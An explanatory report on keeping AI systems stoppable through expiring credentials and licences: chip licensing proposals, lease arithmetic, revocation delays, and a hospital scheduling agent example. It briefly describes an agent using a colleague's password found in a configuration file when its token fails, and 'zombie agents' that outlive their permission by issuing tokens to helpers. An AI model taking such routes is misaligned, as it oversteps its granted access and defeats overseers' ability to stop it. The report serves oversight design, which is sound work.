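AI services use the same kinds of certificates and tokens as other online services, and these expire for the same security reasons. Some researchers and policy institutes also propose renewal-gated operation, meaning that a system may run only while someone keeps renewing its permission, for the chips that run AI models. A regulator or manufacturer could then stop the chips by deliberately letting their permission lapse. When an ordinary credential lapses, by contrast, everyone involved usually wants the service back.

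### How an agent keeps its access during a long task

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task using tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a web browser. The model normally doesn't need to see credentials. A surrounding program, the harness, attaches them to each request and passes the result back to the model.

Suppose a company has an agent match a month of invoices against its payments overnight. The harness needs a key for the model service, an OAuth token for the mailbox where the invoices arrive, and a temporary login to the cloud account that holds the ledger. The key may have no expiry date, but the other two often last about an hour. If the agent starts at 20:00 with a one-hour mailbox token, the mail server returns an error at 21:00, and the harness uses its refresh token to restore access without involving the model. If the refresh token has expired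 too, the harness saves the agent's progress, notifies the person who approved the access, and waits for a new approval. On a Friday evening, that may take until Monday, so the harness should check before starting that the existing approval will last longer than the task.

A harness that can't renew tokens passes the error to the model. The model may report the problem and stop, or it may try to get access another way, such as with a colleague's password it finds in a configuration file. The harness should therefore handle renewal itself, and the agent should have access to only the credentials its task needs.

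Long tasks need many renewals. If the harness renews a one-hour token every 40 minutes, a 24-hour task needs 35 renewals. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 30 per cent. Retrying each failed renewal once, with the same independent chance of failure, cuts this to about 0.35 per cent.

A lapse can also leave work half done. If the agent pays a supplier but the cloud login lapses before the agent records the payment, restarting the task could pay the supplier twice. The harness can prevent this by saving progress after every step and giving each payment a unique number, so the payment service rejects a repeat.

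Agents that work in parallel can lock one another out. Some authorisation servers issue a new refresh token at every exchange and treat a second use of the old one as a sign of theft. If ten copies of an agent share a refresh token, the server may cancel access for all ten when a second copy uses it. Each copy needs its own token, or one program has to renew the shared token for all of them.

When the mailbox token expires, the agent loses access to the mailbox, but the model keeps running and can still use every tool whose credential is valid. An operator who stops renewing an agent's one-hour tokens therefore ends its access within about an hour.

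It is hard to find a confirmed case of an expired certificate or token stopping a major AI service in 2025 or 2026. The closest candidate is the Microsoft 365 outage of August 2026, which affected the Copilot assistant along with email and Teams, but an expired certificate is only a suspected cause. Copilot failed with the other services because they shared an authentication system, so the inventory for an AI service should include the login systems it shares with ordinary software.

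### Chips that stop without a licence

A government that approves a chip's export has little control over the chip once it leaves the country. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund in defence of a US bill against chip smuggling, gives an estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled to China in 2024. If chips needed a renewed licence to run, a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence expired, wherever it was.

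*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The manufacturer or a regulator would periodically renew a licence key, and the module would block the chip from operating if it lacked a current key or its firmware was out of date.

CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, but their makers had not designed these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate protection.

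The research organisation RAND published its own study, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, ten days later. According to the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the study covers the threats such mechanisms would face and the possible defences. One mechanism in the study is offline licensing, in which the chip needs a licence file but no network connection.

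Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, possibly within a year. The licence is a small file that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic steps in which a chip works. The regulator signs it with a private key. The chip then follows this procedure:

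1. At start-up, or when its last allowance runs out, the chip looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the identity number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is plausible and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. It records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
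4. It reduces the meter as it works.
5. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses all computation and requests one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in a little under six days.

The licence contains no date, so setting the clock back would not extend it, though doing so helped some Chromecast owners in their outage. To see what happens when the licence runs out, a tester would need one with a very small allowance, because setting the clock forward would not make it expire.

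The design has no grace period, so one failed renewal can hold up a large training job, in which thousands of chips need one another's results. If one renewal in 100,000 fails and a job uses 10,000 chips, each round of renewals has about a 10 per cent chance of halting at least one chip and holding up the rest. To reduce interruptions, Petrie suggests that each chip store several licences. But an owner could stockpile them to keep the chips running after the regulator stops issuing more, so the regulator may want proof that the owner has used the old licences before it issues new ones.

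The chip's memory also limits how short a licence can be. A secure way to record used licences is to burn a tiny fuse for each one, and Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a five-year service life, each licence has to last 18 days on average.

Petrie would have a regulator approve the licences, because a manufacturer might hesitate to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity. The manufacturer could still distribute them from its own servers. For chips with no network connection, the owner could email the chips' identity numbers and load the licences by hand.

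### Building the check into the circuits

Firmware runs in one place, where an attacker with the right equipment might disable the check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each controls an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and stops it when the block's own allowance reaches zero. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip. On Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area.

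In the main version, each block generates a random number, and the authoriser (whoever issues the licences) signs a licence for that number only. This stops anyone from using a licence twice, but it changes how the chip recovers from a power cut.

| | Firmware design | Security blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already sold | Can receive it as an update | Cannot receive it |
| Authoriser's public key | In the firmware, so an update can replace it | In the circuit, permanently |
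| After a power cut | Starts with a spare licence from memory | Waits for the authoriser |
| Main weakness | Physical attacks on a single mechanism | Faults in the circuits that no update can repair |

Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. A data centre that lost power for a minute would therefore need new licences for all its chips, even if the old allowances had days left. Petrie proposes making licences last for days to cover a broken network connection, but that does not help after a restart.

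The number of licences could also slow recovery. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to about 23,000 licences a second. If a site with 100,000 chips lost power, it would need 100 million licences at once. An authoriser working at that rate would take more than an hour to issue them, even if it had no other customers. To go faster, the authoriser would need spare capacity or a way to cover many blocks with one signature.

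### Rules more flexible than on and off

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let a chip enforce more detailed rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof box that contains the AI chip and a small supervisor processor, which monitors every instruction and data transfer. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) gives compliance with a licensing scheme and limits on the type and size of computations as possible rules. When a licence expired, a flexHEG could in principle refuse large training runs but let smaller jobs continue.

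*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) presented the technology as a basis for international governance of AI, in which several countries would set the rules together. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a longer study, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), published in three parts.

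FlexHEGs are still a concept, and Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend developing offline licensing in parallel to reduce risks sooner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) is more cautious, suggesting that governments and AI developers might adopt licensing in future if the risks justified it, or when dealing with less trusted parties.

### Nvidia's objection and the replies

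Nvidia, which makes most of the chips at issue, rejected such controls in August 2025. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator had just summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door. David Reber, the company's chief security officer, denied that they did in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, and argued that no chip should have a back door. The post was partly meant to reassure Chinese customers, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

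**A single point of failure.** Nvidia points out that its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and that a built-in control could stop them all. CNAS would apply licences mainly to data-centre AI chips, which excludes most of these examples, but many hospitals and transport companies rely on services that run in data centres. The outages at O2 and Azure Storage support Nvidia's point. In both cases, spare machines did not help because they all depended on the same certificate.

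Petrie notes that chips would stop permanently if someone destroyed every copy of the authoriser's key. The countermeasures include backups in several places, licences that last for days, and satellite links or couriers when the network fails. Different batches of chips could also have different keys.

Petrie also suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, which makes theft harder but can make renewal less reliable. Suppose each of three regulators is unable to sign 1 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons. If all three must sign, renewal fails about 3 per cent of the time. If any two are enough, it fails about 0.03 per cent of the time. A thief still needs two keys, and no single government can stop the chips by refusing to sign.

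The permanent public key in the security blocks is harder to justify. Petrie made it permanent so that nobody could replace it by mistake or on purpose. But if someone steals the matching private key, the blocks will accept forged licences for as long as the chips last. Nobody can change the key in these circuits, whereas the owner of an old phone can sometimes install a new root certificate. Using a separate key for each batch limits the damage but does not repair the affected chips.

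Nvidia calls kill switches "a gift to hackers" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. This criticism applies more to a chip that obeys an "off" command than to one that needs a licence to keep running. One forged command could stop the first kind immediately. The second kind takes no "off" command, so an attacker would have to block renewals until the chip's allowance ran out, which gives the authoriser time to respond. Petrie, however, uses licences because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place.

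Licensing still gives attackers another target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises this objection to mandatory security mechanisms in general. Petrie accepts that a flaw in a security block could stop legitimate use, and expects normal testing of chip components to reduce the risk. However, Ericsson's software had passed its customers' tests before its certificate expired.

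Nvidia warns that controls built into chips would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, shares the concern and adds that such controls could increase power use, heat or delays. CNAS replies that licensing doesn't require secret monitoring or back doors, and that some companies already sell hardware with operating licences.

CNAS also argues that licences would let the US replace broad export bans with narrower ones. In December 2024, it proposed exempting hardware from new restrictions if it had an agreed set of security features (CNAS, 2024). This would benefit customers who would otherwise get no chips, but it offers little to a company in an allied country that can already buy chips without a licence. Such a company also has good reason to worry that a foreign government could stop its data centre. Shared control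 of the keys would help, but of the objections to licences, this one still has the weakest answer.

Nvidia has since released Sentry, a product for stopping AI agents. Lacsina reported in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (September 2026) that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it crosses a security boundary. Sentry is compatible with the 2025 post if the customer controls it, because Nvidia objected to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. Unlike an expired chip licence, which stops everything on the chip, Sentry isolates the misbehaving agent.

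### The Chip Security Act checks location

The Chip Security Act, the US bill that has attracted most of this debate, would make exporters verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, company declarations or signals whose travel time shows roughly where a chip is. It would not require chips to have an expiring licence, and a chip that failed the check would keep running.

CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. The group agrees with Nvidia that chips should not have kill switches, so in its reply it defends location checks, not licences. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a provision that would have the government assess whether further mechanisms, including a kill switch, are needed. The two may be describing different versions of the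 bill, since the text changed between May 2025 and March 2026.

The bill was still under negotiation in November 2026. In July, its backers expected to get it into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 18 November, Rehman wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the final text should appear in December. The committee version Rehman examined would give the government up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

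The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately they could track location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Even if Foster's account is accurate, it does not show that a licence that can stop the chip is feasible, because a location check is much simpler.

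### Two models withdrawn, June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop an AI service without an expiring licence. On 12 June, the AI company Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an export control directive had ordered the company to suspend access by foreign nationals. Anthropic went further than the order required, possibly because it could not reliably tell its users' nationalities.

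The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026). Before that, Anthropic worked with regulators on stronger safeguards. These included a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to block attempts at exploitation (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). The company then restored access gradually.

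An expiry stops a system when nobody acts, but this stop needed a government order and a company that obeyed it. If Anthropic had refused, the models would have kept running until someone forced it to comply. A licensed chip would stop once its allowance ran out, whether or not its owner cooperated.

Customers also had no expiry date to put in an inventory. Their keys for the model service could be valid and still not give them access to either model, so renewing a key early or keeping a spare credential would not have helped. A customer could prepare only by having another model ready, preferably from another company, and testing its software with that model beforehand.

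The order also affected how long the June stop lasted, because the service could not return until the government agreed. O2 restored its network in less than a day because everyone involved wanted it back. If a regulator deliberately withheld a chip licence, the owner could likewise wait weeks for approval, even with a replacement ready to install within minutes. For such a stop, 19 days is therefore a better guide than the few hours that most certificate outages last.

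There seems to be no reliable public figure for what the withdrawal cost Anthropic or its customers. Customers who could switch to another model had to pay for the switch and accept any loss of quality, and the rest had to wait. According to Greenberg Traurig, AI developers and their customers also face a longer-term expense because they now have to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

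A chip-level shutdown would probably cost more per day, because the hardware would be idle too. In June, Anthropic could still use its computers for other models. If a company rents 10,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each and their licences lapse, it pays $480,000 a day for idle chips, or about $9 million over 19 days. These figures exclude the delay to its work and any losses to its customers.

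## Setting the renewal terms for an AI system

Whoever sets up renewal-gated operation for an AI system has to decide how long each lease lasts and how often the system tries to renew it. A long lease keeps the system running when the renewal service breaks down, but also after somebody has decided to stop it.

### The arithmetic of a lease

Suppose a lease lasts L hours, the system first tries to renew it after a fraction f of that time, and every successful renewal starts a fresh lease of L hours. The renewal slack is then (1 − f)L hours, and the system survives any failure of the renewal service up to that length. If the authoriser withholds permission just after a renewal, the system can run for another L hours. That is the stop delay. To survive a failure of D hours, the lease has to be:

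L = D ÷ (1 − f)

Past outages give a rough idea of D, the time a renewal service might be down. O2 took almost 23 hours to restore its network, and the Teams outage lasted about 6.8 hours. These times are only a guide because neither company was repairing a renewal service for AI. If the system first tries to renew after a third of the lease, it needs a 34.5-hour lease to survive an outage as long as O2's and a 10.2-hour lease to survive one as long as the Teams outage.

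| First attempt after | Lease to survive 6.8 hours | Lease to survive 23 hours | Time between renewals of the longer lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the lease | 20.4 hours | 69 hours | 46 hours |
| One third | 10.2 hours | 34.5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| One tenth | 7.6 hours | 25.6 hours | 2.6 hours |
| One hundredth | 6.9 hours | 23.2 hours | 14 minutes |

The usual rule for web certificates, renewal after two thirds of the lifetime, is a poor choice here because it makes the stop delay three times as long as the longest failure the system can survive. Earlier renewal reduces this ratio, but the stop delay can never be shorter than that failure, because the system can't distinguish a breakdown of the renewal service from the authoriser's decision to stop it.

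Even 23 hours may be too little. Microsoft took about three days to restore the shared authentication behind Microsoft 365 in August 2026. With f at one third, a system would need a 108-hour lease to survive an outage that long.

In the worst case, the system has L left when the authoriser withholds permission. If the authoriser does this at a random moment, the time left is between (1 − f)L and L, which averages about 29 hours with the 34.5-hour lease.

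Slow networks and inaccurate clocks can add to the delay, so the system has to allow for both, as Gray and Cheriton's design does. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), a design for supercomputers, each machine times its lease on a clock that only counts forwards, so nobody can extend the lease by changing the date.

An authoriser that loses its records in a crash can't assume that a system has stopped until the longest lease has run out. Gray and Cheriton handled a similar problem in their file server, which stored the length of the longest lease it had granted and, after a restart, waited that long before changing any file.

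Measuring a lease only in hours is misleading when the system is fast. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that an agent making 100 requests a second could make 6,000 unauthorised ones in a minute. A lease can therefore limit the number of actions as well as the time, and end when the system reaches either limit. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends such limits because nobody can yet guarantee that a cancellation will reach every part of a system in time.

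Agents that pass work to other agents can multiply the stop delay. If an agent gives a helper a new eight-hour token just before its own expires, and the helper does the same for another, the last helper may still be working almost 24 hours after the first agent's final renewal. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls agents that outlive their permission in this way "zombie agents". *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a rule against this, under which a helper's permission can't last longer than that of the agent that granted it. The rule has to limit when the permission ends, not just how long it lasts, because otherwise an agent with an eight-hour token may still issue another eight-hour token in its last minute.

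### Refusal and silence

The trade-off is much easier to manage if the authoriser can explicitly refuse a renewal request. The system then receives a new lease and continues, receives a refusal and stops at once, or receives nothing and continues until its lease runs out.

If the system requests renewal every ten minutes and has a 24-hour lease, the authoriser can stop it within ten minutes by refusing a request, as long as the connection works. The system can also keep running through a renewal service outage of up to 23 hours and 50 minutes. Stopping it can take up to 24 hours, but only when the authoriser can't reach it.

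A refusal to renew the lease must be signed, just as the lease is. If the system acted on unsigned refusals, anyone on the network could stop it, so it should treat an unsigned refusal as if no reply had arrived. It must also store a genuine refusal so that the refusal still applies after a restart. Otherwise, the system might keep running on an older lease that has not yet expired.

Without a lease that expires, a refusal takes effect only if the message gets through. Gray and Cheriton compare leases with the Andrew file system, which at first checked every local copy of a file with the server and later switched to what were effectively leases that never expired. This was more efficient, but after a communication failure the system could no longer guarantee that the copies were current. Similarly, an AI system whose permission to run never expired would keep running indefinitely if somebody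 cut its connection before the refusal arrived.

OpenAI has built an active stop for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

1. A monitoring system finds a problem and sends the job's identity number to Control Room.
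2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. The job makes its next request to the model.
4. The program that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, or someone shuts it down or tampers with it, the program refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns.

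On this description, a cached permission works like a very short lease. It lets OpenAI stop jobs quickly even when the stop message can't reach them, but a Control Room failure of a few minutes would halt all the company's frontier research jobs. That is a sensible choice for research, where a halt mainly loses time. OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing a model from its public services.

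Microsoft made the opposite choice for the tokens that give people access to email and files. It had tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. Under its current scheme, Continuous Access Evaluation, the login service notifies other services of events such as an administrator disabling an account, and they reject that user's tokens. Because of these messages, Microsoft lets a token last up to 28 hours instead of the usual one hour. It warns that a message may take 15 minutes to have an effect.

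A long-lived token is safe only with services that receive the messages cancelling it. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) reports tests of 740 Microsoft services, of which 33 supported the scheme. In a small set of timed trials, Teams and SharePoint mostly rejected a cancelled token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Seven of the 33 services issued the longer-lived tokens. A thief whose activity triggers none of the listed events could use one of these for up to 28 hours, so an operator should test that every service rejects cancelled tokens before extending token lifetimes.

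### Work that continues after the stop

A refusal to renew an agent's credential stops new requests, but a request the agent has already sent may still take effect. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that cancelling the credential does not cancel such a request, and that nobody can recall information the agent has already passed on.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that appears to have stopped. The controller has received confirmation of the cancellation, the token is invalid and the program has exited. But a worker at another company can still act on a message the agent had put in that company's queue. In their tests, an action the agent had already scheduled went ahead when the controller only sent a cancellation or only stopped issuing new permissions. It failed when the service carrying out the action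 also checked whether the permission behind it was still valid.

The stop delay has to include the longest time an action can wait in a queue. If an agent has an eight-hour lease and schedules text messages up to three days ahead, its last message may go out more than three days after the authoriser withholds permission, unless somebody cancels the scheduled messages at the phone company.

### What automatic renewal leaves out

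Automatic renewal works for websites because a certificate authority only has to verify that the applicant controls the domain, which a program can check. If a lease exists so that somebody regularly decides whether an AI system should continue, a program that renews it without asking anyone removes that decision, and the renewed lease shows only that the renewal program is running.

Some of the checks can still be automatic. The renewal service can refuse to issue a new token if the system is running an unapproved version of its software, has used up its allowed number of actions or has stopped sending logs to its monitor. The last check would guard against an unnoticed monitoring failure like the one at Equifax. But a program can't easily check whether the task is still worth doing or whether the system is doing it in a way its owner would accept.

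People can't make that judgement every few hours. A 34.5-hour lease renewed after a third of its length needs about two approvals a day. A company with 20 such agents would need about 42 a day, which would take seven hours every day, including weekends, at ten minutes each. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people tire of too many requests and give broad, lasting approvals, but that too few requests leave outdated permissions in place.

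### Short tokens under a longer grant

The usual approach has two layers. A person reviews the system and approves a grant lasting perhaps 30 days. A program then issues tokens that last a few hours and renews them automatically, but no token can outlast the grant. OAuth already works this way when an application renews short-lived tokens under a user's longer approval.

A reviewer can stop the system by cancelling the grant, which makes the program refuse the next token request. If the reviewers do nothing, the system stops when the grant ends. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, adds three useful limits to automatic renewal: a renewal can extend an agent's time but never its permissions, every renewal is logged, and the agent can renew only a set number of times.

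The weak point is the time between reviews. If a system renews every ten minutes and a person reviews it every 30 days, each human decision covers 4,320 automatic renewals. The log looks like close supervision, but a change in the system's task or surroundings on day 2 may go unnoticed until day 30. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight agents in commercial use and found that a user's consent could remain usable after the circumstances that justified it had changed.

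Certain events should therefore trigger an early review, such as a new model version, a new tool, a change in the agent's instructions or an unusual rise in its activity. Changes that nobody listed as triggers will not prompt an early review.

A renewal review can become a formality. A reviewer who has approved an agent eleven times without finding a problem will probably spend less time on the twelfth. Requiring the reviewer to check a random sample of the agent's work and record the result helps prevent this. If 60 randomly chosen actions contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5 per cent.

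A grant can also lapse because everyone forgot to renew it. It belongs in the inventory with an owner and a deputy, and it needs more time for renewal than a token does because a reviewer may be ill or on leave.

### A worked example: hospital appointments

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to manage outpatient appointments at four clinics. The agent answers questions about the timetable, books free slots, and moves or cancels appointments when a doctor is away. The numbers here are illustrative, and a real hospital would use its own.

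**Leases.** A wrong answer about opening hours does little harm, but a wrongly cancelled scan might delay a diagnosis. The permissions should therefore have different lengths. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) divides a standard lease by a weight for risk, so that an agent might have 60 minutes to read data and 20 minutes to change it. With a standard lease of eight hours and weights of one, two and four, the hospital gets these terms:

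| Permission | Lease | Survives a complete renewal failure of | Longest stop delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the timetable | 8 hours | 7 hours 50 minutes | 12 hours |
| Book a free slot | 4 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes | 8 hours |
| Move or cancel an appointment | 2 hours | 1 hour 50 minutes | 6 hours |

The harness requests new tokens every ten minutes, so a refusal normally takes effect within that time. The appointment database checks the token on every request, so stopping the agent doesn't require its cooperation. The time in the last column is four hours longer than the lease because of the second renewal site, explained below.

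The agent normally moves or cancels about 30 appointments an hour. Each token for that permission also has a limit of 100 actions, which is enough for two hours of ordinary work. If a fault made the agent cancel one appointment a second, it would reach the limit in less than two minutes. The time limit alone would allow 7,200 cancellations. The renewal service should refuse a new token to any agent that reaches the limit early, and alert the on-call manager. If several copies of the agent share the limit, the database has to check and reduce the number of actions left in a single step, or two copies could both use the last action.

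An alert goes to the on-call engineer after three failed requests, which take about half an hour. The engineer then has roughly an hour and a half before the agent loses its power to cancel, and more than seven hours before it stops completely. The hospital sets the grant to last 42 days and starts each review on day 28, which leaves two weeks to complete it.

When the scheduling agent's token expires, the system enters a safe state in which the agent makes no more changes, existing appointments stay as they are, and the appointment page shows patients a telephone number. A lapse is riskiest while the agent is moving an appointment. If the agent cancels the old slot and its token expires before it books the new one, the patient has no appointment. The agent should book the new slot first, or the database should make both changes together.

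Staff also need a list of unfinished work. *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, sorts tasks after a failure into those with a confirmed result, those still under way and those that are blocked. It restarts an unfinished task only if it can issue a new lease, and otherwise tries again later or refers the task to a person. The hospital can do the same, but a person or program has to check the database before restarting a task, because a request with no confirmation may still have succeeded. Reminder messages already waiting at the phone company have to be cancelled separately.

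This safe state works because a hospital can go without new bookings for a day. Software that monitors patients' heart rates would need a different safe state, in which it still sounded alarms but could no longer adjust equipment.

**Staggered dates.** The four clinics have separate grants that end a week apart, so the hospital does one review a week and a forgotten review stops the agent at only one clinic. No grant ends on a weekend or public holiday. Staggering the tokens would achieve little, because the harness renews them every ten minutes. If the renewal service failed, all tokens of one kind would expire within ten minutes of one another, whatever their original dates.

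A fail-closed system gives an attacker a way to stop it. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a design in which agents halt when they can't reach the renewing authority, acknowledges that somebody who blocks the network could keep them all halted. It recommends several network routes and a standby site elsewhere. The hospital's standby site should have its own power, network supplier and login system, and its certificates should come from a different CA and expire on different dates. Otherwise, a fault that stops one site may well stop both.

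With a second site, the agent may also keep renewing at the standby after staff have cancelled the grant at the main site. Normally the two sites share cancellations within seconds, but if they lose contact, the standby can go on renewing for four hours. For each further four hours, an on-call manager has to phone the person responsible for the grant, check that nobody has cancelled it, and confirm this at the standby. This arrangement accounts for the longest stop delay in the table. A 23-hour failure of the main site would need five such calls.

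As a manual fallback, the hospital saves the next three days of appointments every hour where staff can open them without the agent or its login system. If the agent normally makes 600 changes a day and a clerk can make 12 an hour, replacing it fully would take 50 hours of work a day. The hospital won't have that many spare clerks, so it decides in advance to handle only urgent referrals and appointments in the next two days, which might be 120 changes, or ten hours of work.

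**Drills.** Every three months, the hospital practises at one clinic on a quiet weekday:

1. Cancel the agent's grant and measure the time until the database rejects its last request. More than ten minutes is a failure.
2. Restore the grant, block the main renewal site and check that the standby takes over.
3. Block both sites and let each permission expire in turn, while clerks handle appointments by hand.
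4. Unblock the sites, go through the unfinished work and count the patients who lost an appointment or received two.

Many operators will be tempted to skip the third step because it takes a full working day. They can test the software on a laboratory copy, but not whether the clerks can find the list of appointments.

### Requests for a longer lease after an outage

Suppose both renewal sites fail one Monday for nine hours. The agent loses its power to cancel after about two hours and stops completely after eight. The next morning, the head of the outpatient department asks for all the leases to be doubled.

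The person who sets the renewal terms should be the one who would answer for the harm if the agent could not be stopped in time. In a hospital, that might be the medical director. The department and the engineers should give evidence, but neither should decide alone, because a longer lease makes their work easier while much of the added risk falls on patients. The same goes for the agent's supplier. The hospital should name the decision-maker before the first outage, when nobody is under pressure.

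The request should come with a written record that contains:

- the times at which renewal failed, the alert arrived, somebody found the cause and renewal worked again
- what the stoppage cost patients and staff
- how much longer the agent could run after a refusal that failed to arrive, in hours and in actions
- the results of the latest drill
- the other remedies the engineers considered

In this case, the record might show that the engineer received the alert after 30 minutes but spent five and a half hours trying to log in, because her login depended on the service that had failed. With a separate emergency login, the outage would have lasted three and a half hours. The agent could have booked appointments throughout, losing only the ability to move and cancel them. Doubling the lease for cancellations would have added two hours to the stop delay and required a higher limit on actions,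 because four hours of ordinary work uses about 120 actions. The emergency login is the better remedy, and it would not lengthen the stop delay.

Outages lead to complaints and costs, but nobody notices the danger of a long stop delay until they need to stop the agent and can't. People who rely on the incident record will therefore tend to choose a longer lease. Drills help to correct this by measuring the stop delay so that it can be compared with the hours of downtime.

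If the medical director approves an extension, it should have an end date that the renewal service enforces automatically. A good end date is the day the engineers expect to finish the repair, with a limit of perhaps 30 days. After that, the lease returns to its old length unless the director approves another extension on a new record. The extension should cover only the permissions that need it and add no new ones. The system should also log each time the agent relies on the extra hours, much as Kubernetes records which programs still use an old token. If the log is empty after 30 days, there is no reason to continue the extension.

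Without an end date, leases only get longer, because hardly anyone asks for a shorter one. An operator that sets its lease to one and a half times its longest outage would increase it from about 10 hours to 34.5 after a single failure like O2's, and would keep it there even if it never had another. The operator should therefore consider at each yearly review whether the lease could be shorter. If no renewal failure in the past year lasted more than two hours, the lease can probably be shortened.

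Extension requests during an outage need a separate rule, since the renewal service can't grant them while it is down. The hospital could keep an emergency code, split between two managers, that extends the leases once by up to four hours. The database should accept the code only when the renewal service hasn't responded. If it also accepted the code after a refusal, the code could be used to overrule a decision to stop. Anyone who obtained both halves could still block a refusal and use the code, so the hospital has to add those four hours to every figure in the last column of its table.
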